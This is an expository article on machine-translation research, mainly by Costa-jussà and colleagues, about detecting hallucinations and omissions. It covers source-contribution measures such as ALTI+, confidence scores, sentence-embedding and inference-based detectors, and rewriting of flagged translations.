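# Marta R. Costa-jussà's work on detecting hallucinations and omissions in machine translation

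## Hallucinations and omissions, and why they are hard to catch

Machine translation systems automatically convert text or speech from one language into another. Current systems are neural networks trained on large collections of sentences paired with their translations, and their output is mostly sound for widely used languages. Occasionally, though, a system produces a fluent sentence unrelated to its input, which researchers call a hallucination. A system can also drop part of the input without leaving a visible gap, which they call an omission. Someone who reads only the target language may be unable to notice either error.

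Marta R. Costa-jussà, a researcher at Meta's FAIR laboratory, has worked on detecting both hallucinations and omissions. She was at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona when the European Research Council awarded her a Starting Grant for research on translating text and speech (UPC, 2020). *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, introduced ALTI+, a method for estimating how much each input token contributes to a translation. She is the last-named author of two later papers on detection, *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at the ACL conference in 2023, and *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023), which presents a dataset of human-labelled errors. All of this is joint work, and the order of names does not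 show who had which idea. In March 2026, *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presented Meta's translation system for more than 1,600 languages; the title page lists Costa-jussà and David Dale as its technical leadership.

Costa-jussà has also studied severe errors other than hallucinations and omissions. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues call some errors critical or catastrophic because of their effect on users. They studied one such error, toxic language that the system adds, by translating more than 472,000 English sentences into 164 languages.

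### How a translation model writes a sentence

The models in the two detection papers are encoder-decoder networks. Software first cuts the source text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. The encoder reads all the source tokens and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. It works from two inputs: the encoder's vectors, and the target prefix, meaning whatever it has already written. From these it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The chosen token joins the prefix, and the cycle repeats until the decoder produces a special token that marks the end. For a source $x$ and a translation $y$ of $T$ tokens, the probability of the whole translation is the product of the steps:

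$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the prefix before token $t$. The formula does not fix how much the source and the prefix must each count. In any language, many words can be predicted from the preceding words alone. After "The staff were very friendly and", the word "helpful" is a good guess whatever the source is about. A decoder that has made a wrong start can therefore continue from its own prefix, and each new token makes the wrong start look more like the beginning of a normal sentence. The result is fluent because the decoder has learned to predict plausible next words. Beam search, the usual procedure for choosing tokens, keeps several partial translations instead of one, but it ranks them by the same probabilities.

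Some direct evidence supports this account. Ferrando and colleagues induced hallucinations by inserting an out-of-place token into the prefix, and found that the model made little use of the source. The fluent continuation seems to draw on the training data. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) examined 44 different English outputs that had no connection with their German sources. Only four were exact copies of training sentences, but the outputs contained long stretches of wording that occur often in the training data.

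Omissions can arise more simply than hallucinations. The decoder stops when the end token becomes the most probable continuation, and a standard model has no separate check that the translation covers every part of the source.

Omnilingual MT, a current system, comes in both an encoder-decoder version and a decoder-only version. Most large language models use the decoder-only design, in which source and translation form one continuous sequence.

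### Types of error

The best-known example in this literature comes from a German text about a holiday: "Die Zimmer beziehen, die Fenster mit Aussicht öffnen, tief durchatmen, staunen." It invites guests to move into their rooms, open the windows onto the view, breathe deeply and marvel. The system that Guerreiro and colleagues studied translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Nothing in the German supports the English, which makes this a *fully detached* hallucination. The system also produced this sentence for a German line about mobile phones that can do everything except laundry and vacuuming.

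A hallucination is *strongly detached* if much of it, but not all, lacks support in the source. For example, the translation of a German complaint about the high price of bus and underground tickets, especially in Stockholm, kept only the city and described a hotel "in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station". *Oscillatory* hallucinations repeat words or phrases without cause. One German sentence meant that people speak of an aporia when the underlying rules make a compromise impossible, but the translation was "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

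An omission can be much harder to see. In an English-Spanish example from *HalOmi*, the first of two source sentences says that the discovery of a man's tomb in 1922 made him a celebrity. The second adds that robbers had emptied many tombs of the past but left this one virtually undisturbed. The Spanish translation is correct for the first sentence but omits the second.

Ordinary mistranslation differs from all of these because the wrong words still correspond to something in the source. For example, one translation of a German sentence about the film director Murnau renders *Theaterproben* (theatre rehearsals) as "theater tests". The mistake is easy to explain because *Probe* can mean either a rehearsal or a test. In *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues have annotators ask whether the wrong word and some source word belong to a common category of meaning, whether they are semantically connected,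 and whether any reasonable theory could link them. The word counts as hallucinated only if the answer to all three questions is no.

Studies define hallucinations and omissions differently. Some earlier work treated omissions as a form of hallucination, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues class them as less severe errors, called "undergeneration". *HalOmi* grades both by length: one or two words, at least three words but not all, or practically the whole text. The categories also overlap in practice, since most of the full hallucinations in *HalOmi* are also full omissions. In the hotel example, an output that is wholly about the staff also leaves out the windows and the view.

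Trained people don't always agree either. Guerreiro and colleagues gave 400 translations to two professional translators and measured their agreement with kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 for full detachment, 0.86 for oscillation and 0.73 for omissions, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. Because the labels for strong detachment are uncertain, any detector's score on that category is uncertain too.

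### Why detection is hard

The errors are rare. Guerreiro and colleagues report that earlier studies found hallucinations in 0.2 to 2% of translations of text similar to the training data, but those studies used noisy data, languages with little data, or weaker models. With cleaner data and a stronger model, Guerreiro's team expected a rate near the bottom of that range. At that rate, someone who reads 500 random translations might find one hallucination, far too few to test a detector on.

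Because these errors are rare, they also have little effect on the scores developers use to compare systems, which are usually averages over a whole test set. If 1,000 translations each score 80 out of 100, and two of them turn into hallucinations that score zero, the average falls only to 79.84. Dale and colleagues note in the ACL paper that hallucinations have a low impact on such averages but can have a dramatic one on users, who are unlikely to trust a system again after it has translated a sentence about a view as one about hotel staff. Ropers, Dale and colleagues (2024), a team that includes Costa-jussà, point out that test sets may also overlap with training data, which can inflate a model's score. They turned to red teaming, in which people deliberately look for inputs that produce critical errors.

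An average also leaves out how severe each error is. In *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation*, Al Sharou and Specia (2022) give as examples a wrong appointment time and a wrong number in a contract, either of which may be a small slip in the wording but a disaster for the user. Such errors are also hard for users to catch, since people without expertise may struggle to judge whether a translation is reliable (*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation*, 2025). Readers can see that garbled text is wrong, so the *HalOmi* team discarded incomprehensible outputs and kept only errors that could deceive.

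Because natural cases were so scarce, researchers before 2022 mostly provoked hallucinations themselves. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) added a common word to the start of an input sentence and counted a hallucination when the new translation shared almost nothing with the old one. Of the 100 training sentences their model had memorised most strongly, 51 produced hallucinations, compared with one of 100 others chosen at random. In a second experiment, they added 21,000 mismatched sentence pairs to the training data, about 12% of the total. One of the resulting models translated a German remark about avoiding an unpleasant situation as "that is what she said". Such experiments are a sensible way to study where hallucinations come from, but they are weaker evidence about detectors, because a signal that reveals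 a provoked error may be absent when a model fails without interference.

The other shortcut was to identify hallucinations with a rule of thumb that nobody had compared with human judgement. One rule flagged any low-quality translation that the system had also given for other source sentences. Guerreiro and colleagues had translators check 3,415 suspect outputs, 47 of which this rule had flagged. Of those 47, ten were hallucinations and 18 were correct translations. The rule caught only seven of the 118 fully detached hallucinations. A rule that looked for repeated phrases produced no false positives but found only 32 of 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Some studies had looked for outputs whose overlap with a human translation was below 1% on a standard measure, but that threshold flagged only two of 1.3 million outputs.

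### Model confidence, and how to grade a detector

A simpler signal is available at no extra cost, since the decoder computes a probability for each token it writes. Seq-Logprob is the average of the logarithms of these probabilities:

$$\text{Seq-Logprob} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The score is the average natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its translation. If a translation has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the logarithms are about −0.11, −0.22 and −0.11, and the score is −0.14. With probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the logarithms are about −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, and the score is −1.54. A score closer to zero means the model was more confident. Averaging keeps long translations from scoring lower just because they are long. Guerreiro and colleagues hypothesized that a model is not confident when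 it hallucinates.

The formula also has two weaknesses. It does not distinguish between confidence that comes from the source and confidence that comes from the prefix, so the predictable ending of a stock phrase can raise the score of a hallucination. The formula covers only the tokens that the model wrote, not the source content that it left out. In *HalOmi*, the Spanish translation that lost half of the passage about the tomb scored −0.66. The model correctly left the one-word input "Kemet." unchanged, but that output scored −2.76, which makes it look much more suspicious than the incomplete translation.

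Seq-Logprob is an *internal* detector, meaning it uses only the model that made the translation. Internal detectors need no further training data, which matters for languages that have little, but they do require access to the model's probabilities or inner vectors. An *external* detector uses another model. LaBSE turns sentences in many languages into vectors, and a low similarity between the vectors of the source and the translation suggests that the translation may be wrong. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) tests large language models as external detectors of critical changes in meaning. External detectors can judge the output of any system, provided that they handle both languages well enough. Comparison with a human translation would often be more informative than some of these methods, but no human translation exists when a user needs a new text translated.

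Both 2023 papers compare detectors by ROC AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random faulty translation as more suspect than a random sound one. Suppose two faulty translations have Seq-Logprob scores of −2.4 and −0.9, and three sound ones have −0.3, −0.5 and −1.1. The faulty translation has the lower score in five of the six possible pairs of one faulty and one sound translation, so the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *HalOmi* extends the measure to its graded labels by counting how many pairs of different severity a detector puts in the right order.

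The measure does not depend on how common the errors are, which makes it convenient for research but easy to misread in practice. For example, a detector might catch 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flag 5% of other translations. If 200 of 100,000 translations are hallucinations, it would find 180 of them and raise 4,990 false alarms, so only about one flag in 29 would be right.

ROC AUC also made it possible to check whether provoked errors are a fair substitute for natural ones. For *HalOmi*, Dale and colleagues weakened the connection between encoder and decoder by multiplying its output by 0.3, and had the resulting translations annotated by the same protocol as the natural ones. On natural hallucinations, Seq-Logprob scored 0.79 and a detector that measures the source's contribution scored 0.74. On provoked ones, Seq-Logprob scored 0.72 and the source-contribution detector 0.83. The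 tampering was meant to imitate detachment from the source, so it probably favoured the detector that measures the source's contribution.

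## Measuring how much a translation draws on its source

For each token of a translation, ALTI+ estimates how much each source token and each earlier target token contributed to the vector from which the model predicted it. This separates the influence of the source from that of the prefix, whereas Seq-Logprob cannot show which of them the model's confidence came from.

### From vectors to shares

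The translation models in this work are Transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention makes a new vector for every position by adding up transformed copies of the vectors at various positions, each with its own weight. The layer then adds the position's old vector and rescales the total. The rescaling acts on every term of the sum alike, so Ferrando and colleagues can write the output as a sum with one term per input token:

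$$\tilde{x}_i = \sum_j T_i(x_j) + \epsilon$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, $T_i(x_j)$ is what position $i$ receives from it, and $\epsilon$ collects constants that belong to no token. The next step is to ask how close each term comes to the whole output. ALTI+ uses the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, number by number:

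$$d_{i,j} = \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1$$

A term that adds nothing is a vector of zeros, and its distance from the output equals the output's own size, or norm. The method therefore subtracts each distance from the norm, replaces negative results with zero, and divides by the total so that the shares add up to 1:

$$c_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,k})}$$

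For example, a single layer's output might have a norm of 10, with two source tokens at distances 4 and 7 from it and an earlier target word at distance 8. Subtracting each distance from the norm gives 6, 3 and 2, which total 11, so the source contribution is 9/11, or 0.82. If the distances are 9, 9.5 and 3 instead, the differences are 1, 0.5 and 7, and the source contribution falls to 1.5/8.5, or 0.18. One would expect the second pattern when a decoder continues a stock phrase.

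### Through the layers

Measuring contributions in one layer is not enough, because each vector that leaves the encoder already mixes information from several tokens. In Ferrando's German-English model, only 41% of the contribution to a final encoder vector came from the token at the same position. ALTI+ therefore traces every path from an input token to the output. It multiplies the shares along each path and adds the results, which is the same as multiplying the layers' tables of shares together. For example, if a token contributes 0.5 of an intermediate vector, and that vector contributes 0.4 of the next one, the token contributes 0.2 of the next vector through that path.

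The decoder requires one more step because each of its layers receives both the encoder's vectors and the decoder's own vectors from the layer below. The decoder's vectors initially contain only prefix information, but after the first layer they also carry source information. Suppose a second layer takes 0.4 of its output directly from the encoder and 0.6 from decoder vectors whose own source contribution is 0.5. The total source contribution is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. ALTI+ does this calculation for each token at each layer, and summing over all source tokens gives the source contribution to one predicted token.

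The calculation stops at the decoder's last vector, before the softmax turns it into a probability for every word in the vocabulary. ALTI+ can therefore show how much of the vector came from the source, but not why the model preferred one word to another. Like other internal methods, it also requires access to the model's weights. Facebook Research's *evaluation toolkit* includes an implementation for encoder-decoder models.

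### Why attention weights mislead

Attention weights are easier to obtain, and researchers have often used them to judge which source words matter. But the model multiplies each weight by a transformed vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector adds very little.

The clearest case is the special token that marks the end of the source sentence. Dale and colleagues examined NLLB-200, Meta's 2022 translation model for 200 languages, whose smallest version produced the *HalOmi* translations. Most attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) put about 75% of their weight on the end-of-sentence token, whose encoder vector was roughly a tenth the size of the others. If the other vectors have size 1, the end token contributes 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075, while the other tokens can contribute up to 0.25, even though a map of the weights would suggest that the model was ignoring the words.

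Ferrando and colleagues also found that the more attention the end token received, the more of the layer's output came from the prefix. The network seems to skip the source by attending to this token when the source adds little, for instance when completing a word it has already begun. It does this in good translations too.

They tested the contributions on 508 German-English sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. The alignment error rate, where lower is better, was 47.7 for raw attention weights and 38.8 for the contributions from the same layer. Two earlier methods based on vector length scored 41.4 and 42.5. The contributions improved on all three, though many errors remained. The test is also indirect, because a model may legitimately draw on words other than those a person would link.

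### Two averages

A detector needs one number per translation. Let $r_{t,s}$ be the contribution of source token $s$ to target token $t$, in a translation with $S$ source tokens and $T$ target tokens. Dale and colleagues used the first of these averages in the ACL paper and added the second in *HalOmi*:

$$\text{ALTI} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s=1}^{S} r_{t,s} \qquad\qquad \text{ALTI}^{T} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{t,s}$$

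ALTI is the average source contribution per target token, and a low value suggests a hallucination. In one *HalOmi* example, the model turned a bare timestamp into a Spanish sentence about a social security bill, and ALTI was 0.23. ALTI was 0.64 for a correct translation of a remark about Wikipedia. ALTI<sup>T</sup>, or source-token use, is the average contribution of each source token to the whole translation. If many source tokens went unused, the translation is probably missing some of the content.

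Both formulas add up the same table of numbers, and they differ only in whether they divide by $T$ or by $S$. It follows that

$$\text{ALTI}^{T} = \frac{T}{S} \times \text{ALTI}$$

This follows arithmetically from the two definitions. Dale and colleagues do not report it, but the examples in *HalOmi* fit it. The word "Kemet.", which the model copied unchanged, scored 0.69 on both measures. The Spanish translation that lost half of the passage about the tomb had an ALTI of 0.56 and an ALTI<sup>T</sup> of 0.29, as one would expect if it had about half as many tokens as the source. When the model expanded "Bye," into "Hasta luego, amigo", ALTI was 0.58 and ALTI<sup>T</sup> was 1.02, which cannot be a share because it is above 1.

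ALTI<sup>T</sup> is therefore partly a measure of brevity. This helps to a degree, since a translation that drops a clause is usually short. But the average does not show how evenly the model used the source. Four source tokens that each contributed 0.6 have the same average as two that contributed 1.2 and two that contributed nothing. The separate totals for each source token avoid this problem because they can show which words went unused. Normal length ratios also differ between languages, so a cut-off that works for Spanish may not work for Chinese. *HalOmi* compares ALTI<sup>T</sup> with eight other sentence-level detectors, but a plain length ratio is not among them, and it remains unclear how much the token contributions add beyond length.

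### Evidence from provoked hallucinations

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) measured the source's share before ALTI+ existed. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, they adapted layerwise relevance propagation, which passes the predicted token's score backwards through the network. Each layer divides the score among its inputs without changing the total, so the shares of source and prefix add up to 1. Unlike ALTI+, this method explains the score of a specific word, but Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ because it takes less computation.

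Voita and colleagues gave English-French models prefixes from unrelated sentences. The source's influence dropped sharply, even when the false prefix was a single token. Models with more training data drew more on the source. The source's influence also declined as a translation went on, and the team compared only sentences of equal length to keep the results reliable. ALTI has no such control, so a long translation may score lower than a short one even when both are sound. Voita's team also multiplied each source token's total influence by $S/T$ when comparing tokens at different positions, which removes the length effect that remains in ALTI<sup>T</sup>.

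Ferrando's experiment followed the same logic. An out-of-place token in the prefix, the placeholder for unknown words, led the model to rely too little on the source. The team compared the German-English model's translations with and without the token, using BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a case as a hallucination if the translation scored at least 20 without the token and no more than 3 with it.

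Both experiments corrupt the very input whose influence they then measure, so they are weak evidence about a model that writes its own prefix.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, altered the source instead. They misspelled words, capitalised them or inserted an extra token, and let an English-Chinese model generate its own prefix. After a few misspellings, the model translated a sentence about the organisation Republicans Abroad as a notice about administrators' right to delete comments. The team collected 2,200 such hallucinations and measured their source contributions with relevance propagation. The total source contribution was slightly higher than in normal translations, by about 0.1. The end-of-sentence token did not distinguish the hallucinations either, as it supplied 10.8% of the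 source contribution in hallucinations and 11.2% in normal translations.

The pattern of contributions was more revealing than the total. In a normal translation, the most influential source tokens change from step to step. In the hallucinations, the same few tokens, often near the start of the sentence, had the most influence at almost every step. Xu and colleagues trained a detector with fewer than 400 parameters on these patterns and tested it on natural translations that people had labelled. Its ROC AUC was 0.91 for German-English and 0.965 for English-Chinese, compared with about 0.70 and 0.69 when the same features were computed from attention weights. However, the test sets contained a high proportion of hallucinations. When the team ran the detector on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 9 of the 20 translations it ranked as most suspect were hallucinations.

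This result shows that a model can draw heavily on the source and still hallucinate if it draws on the same two or three tokens for every word it writes. It does not refute ALTI, which was a strong sign of fully detached hallucinations in natural German-English translations. The two teams used different attribution methods, and Xu's contrast between high and low total source contributions came from damaged inputs.

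A low source contribution is not conclusive either, because the usual level depends on the language. Ferrando and colleagues ran ALTI+ on M2M, a model that translates between 100 languages, and found a markedly lower source contribution from English into Zulu and Xhosa than from English into French and Spanish. There was no comparable drop from Zulu and Xhosa into English. The researchers suggest that a prefix in a language with little training data may affect the decoder much as a corrupted prefix does, but call for further research. The low values may mean that hallucinations are more likely in those languages, but they do not show which translations are hallucinations.

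### Toxic words and the 40% cut-off

The largest early application of ALTI+ was a study of added toxicity by Costa-jussà and colleagues. They used a larger version of NLLB-200 to translate 472,991 English sentences, most of which describe people by traits such as age, body type or disability, and then used word lists to find toxic terms in the output. They expected these terms to come from either hallucination or mistranslation. One French translation of "I love being chubby" contained a hallucination, a vulgar word that corresponds to nothing in the English. One Catalan translation mistranslated "gangly" as an insult. Only hallucinated terms should have a low source contribution.

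The mean source contribution was 37.5% for toxic words and 39.0% for all words. Part of this small gap may reflect which words were involved, since the means were closer among target words that correspond to the description of the person, at 40.1% for toxic words and 40.7% for the rest. Medians for toxic and non-toxic translations of these descriptions differed significantly in 84% of the languages that contained toxicity, but with so many sentences, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. In a more specific test, low contributions were significantly more common among toxic words in 59% of the languages. The team found no significant correlation between a language's mean source contribution and its rate of toxicity.

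The study treats a source contribution below 40% as a sign that a word is much more likely to be a hallucination. The team chose this threshold because toxicity was particularly high below it, rather than because human labels showed that hallucinations begin there. Of the words that correspond to a description, 54.4% of the toxic ones and 45.2% of the non-toxic ones fall below 40%. If the threshold marked hallucinations, nearly half of these non-toxic translations would be suspect. The threshold is also hard to apply in other settings. An average of 39% across 164 languages would be very low compared with the English-Spanish examples in *HalOmi*, where correct translations score around 0.6 (60%).

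The team also checked whether the translation of a description stayed the same when they changed only the noun, for example from "parent" to "child", and this second signal helped a little. Translations with both a low source contribution and an unstable description made up 11.0% of the total but 22.3% of the toxic ones. But only 0.60% of the translations in this group had a toxic word in the description, against 0.30% overall. Costa-jussà and colleagues present the signal as a way to explain toxicity, not to detect it.

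### Decoder-only language models

ALTI+ uses the boundary between encoder and decoder to tell source from prefix. A decoder-only model has no such boundary, since every token can draw on everything before it in a single sequence. The mathematics is simpler because one table of shares per layer covers all tokens. The analyst then decides which columns count as source.

Costa-jussà co-wrote *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), which extends the approach to models such as GPT-2. Its method, ALTI-Logit, takes the logit of a predicted token (the raw score that enters the softmax) and traces the contributions to that score back to the input. Unlike ALTI+, it can also explain why a model chose one word over another. In one example, GPT-2 chose the right verb form because of the noun "report", the head of the subject.

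In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) applied ALTI to the general-purpose model LLaMA-2 and to Tower, a version of LLaMA-2 trained further on translation. Each prompt contained five sample translations before the sentence to be translated. They added up the contributions of each part of the prompt and averaged them over the output. In one failure, Tower copied the translation from the first sample, and the sentence to be translated contributed about a quarter as much as the first sample's source text.

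The samples also complicate the measurement. Contributions are now divided among the source, the prefix and the samples, so the source's share depends on how the prompt is written. Zaranis and colleagues found that earlier samples usually contributed more than later ones. In the models not trained on translated text, the first sample contributed most in over 95% of cases. Memory limits also forced the team to discard examples with long prompts when they used models of seven billion parameters.

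*Paying More Attention to Source Context* (2024) applies ALTI+ to Chinese-English translations by large language models. In its examples, hallucinated passages show either a drop in source contribution or an unusual emphasis on particular words of the prefix. Shifting the model's attention back towards the source corrected these passages. These selected cases illustrate the mechanism but don't show how often it operates.

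A more recent method, *SPAD* (2025), splits the final probability of each token among seven origins, in systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Four are parts of the text: the user's question, the retrieved documents, the answer so far and the current token. The other three are inside the network and include the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately and which ALTI+ leaves out of its decoder calculation. A division between source and prefix does not separately measure what those blocks add from training.

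## Detecting and rewriting hallucinations in German-English translation

Dale and colleagues wanted to know whether a low source contribution also reveals hallucinations that were not deliberately induced. To test this, they needed natural errors, human labels and the model that had made the errors, all of which Guerreiro and colleagues had released.

### The test bed

Guerreiro and colleagues trained a standard Transformer of about 77 million parameters on two thirds of a German-English collection of 5.8 million sentence pairs. They removed noisy pairs from the remaining third, which left about 1.3 million sentences to translate. They ran ten detection methods over the translations. For most methods, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and sampled another 250 from the worst 0.4%. Professional translators labelled the combined set of 3,415 translations.

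The final version of their paper counts 294 hallucinations (118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory), 1,073 lesser errors and 2,048 correct translations. The ACL paper by Dale and colleagues uses the same 3,415 translations but counts 29 of the lesser errors as hallucinations, for a total of 323 hallucinations and 1,044 lesser errors. The detection results below use the count of 323.

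Seq-Logprob, the model's average confidence in its own tokens, did better than every purpose-built detector Guerreiro's team tried. It roughly matched COMET, a quality measure that needs a human translation for comparison. One of the purpose-built methods flagged translations in which the decoder gave most of its attention to the end of the source sentence, but almost all of those translations were correct. Another used a model trained to spot artificially replaced words, and most of its flags were also false alarms.

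How the set was selected affects later comparisons. The ten methods used to pick translations included Seq-Logprob, but not ALTI or LaBSE. The set therefore contains sound translations that Seq-Logprob had scored badly, which makes it look worse, along with hallucinations it had found, which make it look better. The set excludes any hallucination that all ten methods missed.

### Detection results

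Besides ROC AUC, Dale and colleagues report precision at 90% recall, which is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations when a detector's threshold is set to catch 90% of all hallucinations. They compare two internal detectors, Seq-Logprob and ALTI, with four external ones. COMET-QE estimates translation quality without a human translation, LASER and LaBSE compare sentence vectors, and XNLI tests whether the source and translation imply each other.

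| Detector | ROC AUC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, all | ROC AUC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.830 | 13.9% | 0.935 | 31.0% |
| ALTI | 0.849 | 12.5% | 0.987 | 67.4% |
| COMET-QE | 0.702 | 14.2% | 0.661 | 6.0% |
| LASER | 0.794 | 14.4% | 0.912 | 20.8% |
| LaBSE | 0.917 | 25.9% | 0.985 | 70.3% |
| XNLI | 0.909 | 24.1% | 0.987 | 60.4% |

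ALTI and LaBSE detect fully detached hallucinations much more precisely than Seq-Logprob. To catch 90 out of 100 such hallucinations, Seq-Logprob has to flag about 290 translations, of which 200 are false alarms (a precision of 31.0%). ALTI flags about 134, with 44 false alarms, and LaBSE flags about 128, with 38. ALTI nearly matches LaBSE without using a second model.

The advantage disappears when the task is to detect hallucinations of all types. Catching 90 out of 100 would produce about 560 false alarms with Seq-Logprob, 630 with ALTI and 260 with LaBSE. ALTI's precision of 12.5% is a small gain over the 9.5% that would come from flagging every translation, since 323 of the 3,415 are hallucinations. Its ROC AUC is still slightly higher than Seq-Logprob's, because ROC AUC reflects the whole ranking, while precision at 90% recall depends heavily on the hallucinations that are hardest to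 find.

A later study of the same data, *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation* (2024), also favoured LaBSE, finding it the best single detector. The best pair was LaBSE with CometKiwi, a newer quality estimator.

### Why the detectors differ

ALTI averages the source contribution over all the tokens of a translation, and Dale and colleagues suggest that this is why it works best when most or all of the tokens are hallucinated. For example, suppose correct tokens have a source contribution of 0.6 and hallucinated ones 0.2. A 20-token translation would average 0.2 if every token were hallucinated, but 0.5 if only five were, which may be no lower than the average for many correct translations.

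The score distributions fit this explanation. For both ALTI and Seq-Logprob, the scores of strongly detached hallucinations form two clusters, one near the full hallucinations and one near the ordinary errors. Ordinary errors score much like correct translations. The team suggests looking for partial hallucinations token by token but does not test this in the ACL paper.

Most of the translations that COMET-QE scores badly are faulty, but it gives hallucinations and lesser errors similar scores. Quality estimators are trained mainly on reasonably good translations, so they see few examples of the difference between a poor translation and a disastrous one. Guerreiro's team found that if they kept only the translations that Seq-Logprob flagged and COMET-QE also scored badly, they would lose nearly 80% of the hallucinations that Seq-Logprob had detected.

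LaBSE was the only detector that clearly separated full hallucinations, partial hallucinations and everything else, possibly because its developers trained it to rank translations. LASER also compares sentence vectors, but its training did not include ranking, and its scores for the three groups overlap heavily. However, LaBSE misses most errors that are not hallucinations.

The success of XNLI was less expected, because Dale and colleagues knew of no earlier use of language-inference models in machine translation. These models estimate whether one sentence follows from another. The team used one trained on examples in 15 languages and multiplied the probability that the translation follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the translation. A sentence about friendly hotel staff does not follow from an invitation to open the windows and enjoy the view, so the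 product is close to zero.

Because the test runs in both directions, it also catches many omissions. A translation that drops half a passage may follow from the source with a probability of 0.95, but the full source does not follow from the shortened translation. If that second probability is 0.05, the product of the two is about 0.05. However, nearly all XNLI scores are close to 0 or 1, so they are a poor measure of how severe an error is.

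### From a suspicious set to everyday traffic

None of these precision figures would hold for everyday output, where hallucinations are far rarer than in the labelled set. If 118 translations in the set are fully detached, ALTI's figures imply that it caught 106 of them and wrongly flagged about 51 of the other 3,297, or 1.5%. If 100 of 100,000 everyday translations were fully detached, ALTI would find 90 of them and raise about 1,550 false alarms at the same error rates. Its precision would fall from 67% to between 5 and 6%.

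The detector's real precision would probably be higher. The sound translations in the labelled set were included because some method flagged them as suspicious, and ordinary ones should trigger fewer false alarms. Hallucination rates also vary greatly between systems and languages. *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* (2023) reports rates well above 10% for some translation directions, where the flags of a detector with the same error rates would be correct much more often. Anyone who deploys a detector needs to measure its precision on a random sample of their own traffic.

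### Detect, then rewrite

Flagging a possible hallucination is more useful if the system can also offer a better translation. Guerreiro's team proposed DeHallucinator, which flags translations with low Seq-Logprob, generates ten alternatives for each and keeps the one that COMET-QE scores highest.

The alternative translations come from dropout, which sets a random 30% of this model's internal values to zero during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch dropout off after training. If it stays on, each run uses a slightly different version of the network, so ten runs can produce ten different translations.

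In a test on 200 flagged translations, the share of correct ones rose from 33% to 85%, and the rate of hallucinations fell to about a third of its earlier level. The system had first translated the German line about mobile phones as a remark about friendly staff. The new version was clumsy but recognisably a translation, describing phones "able to do everything except on laundry and dustproofing". Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that most hallucinations happen by chance during generation, since a small disturbance to the network is often enough to avoid them. Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to repair, perhaps because some of them come from wording the model has memorised.

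Dale and colleagues then tested different ways of generating alternative translations and choosing among them. They used 600 sentences, 150 each from the fully detached hallucinations, strongly detached hallucinations, other errors and correct translations. Dropout combined with beam search clearly outperformed random sampling and versions of beam search designed to produce varied output. Quality was still rising at ten alternatives, so a user with enough computing power could generate more.

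Choosing among candidates with LaBSE gave the final translations the highest average COMET score. COMET scores usually lie between −1 and 1, although the difficult sentences in this set lower them. For fully detached hallucinations, the average rose from −1.23 to −0.21 with COMET-QE, −0.17 with ALTI and −0.07 with LaBSE. For lesser errors, COMET-QE did best, raising the average from −0.59 to −0.14, while ALTI raised it only to −0.39. ALTI lowered the average for translations that were already correct from 0.27 to 0.25. Choosing by source contribution, as ALTI does, rules out the worst candidates but is a poor way to pick the best of several reasonable translations.

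COMET-QE does much better at choosing the best of ten candidate translations than it did at detecting hallucinations, because its developers trained it for a similar task. Detection instead requires it to rank the worst translations.

### The human check

Automatic scores might favour some methods, so three members of the research team also judged translations of 200 source sentences. In the original labels, 55% of the old translations were hallucinations, 25% had other errors and 20% were correct, roughly the mix that a good detector would flag. For each sentence, the annotators saw the old translation and the three rewritten ones in random order. A majority vote decided each label, and ties counted as hallucinations.

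| Translation | Hallucination | Other error | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Chosen by ALTI | 22% | 29% | 49% |
| Chosen by COMET-QE | 22% | 24% | 54% |
| Chosen by LaBSE | 16% | 28% | 56% |

All three methods cut hallucinations by more than half. LaBSE left significantly fewer hallucinations than ALTI or COMET-QE (p = 0.01 for both). It also produced significantly more correct translations than ALTI (p = 0.02), but not significantly more than COMET-QE (p = 0.53).

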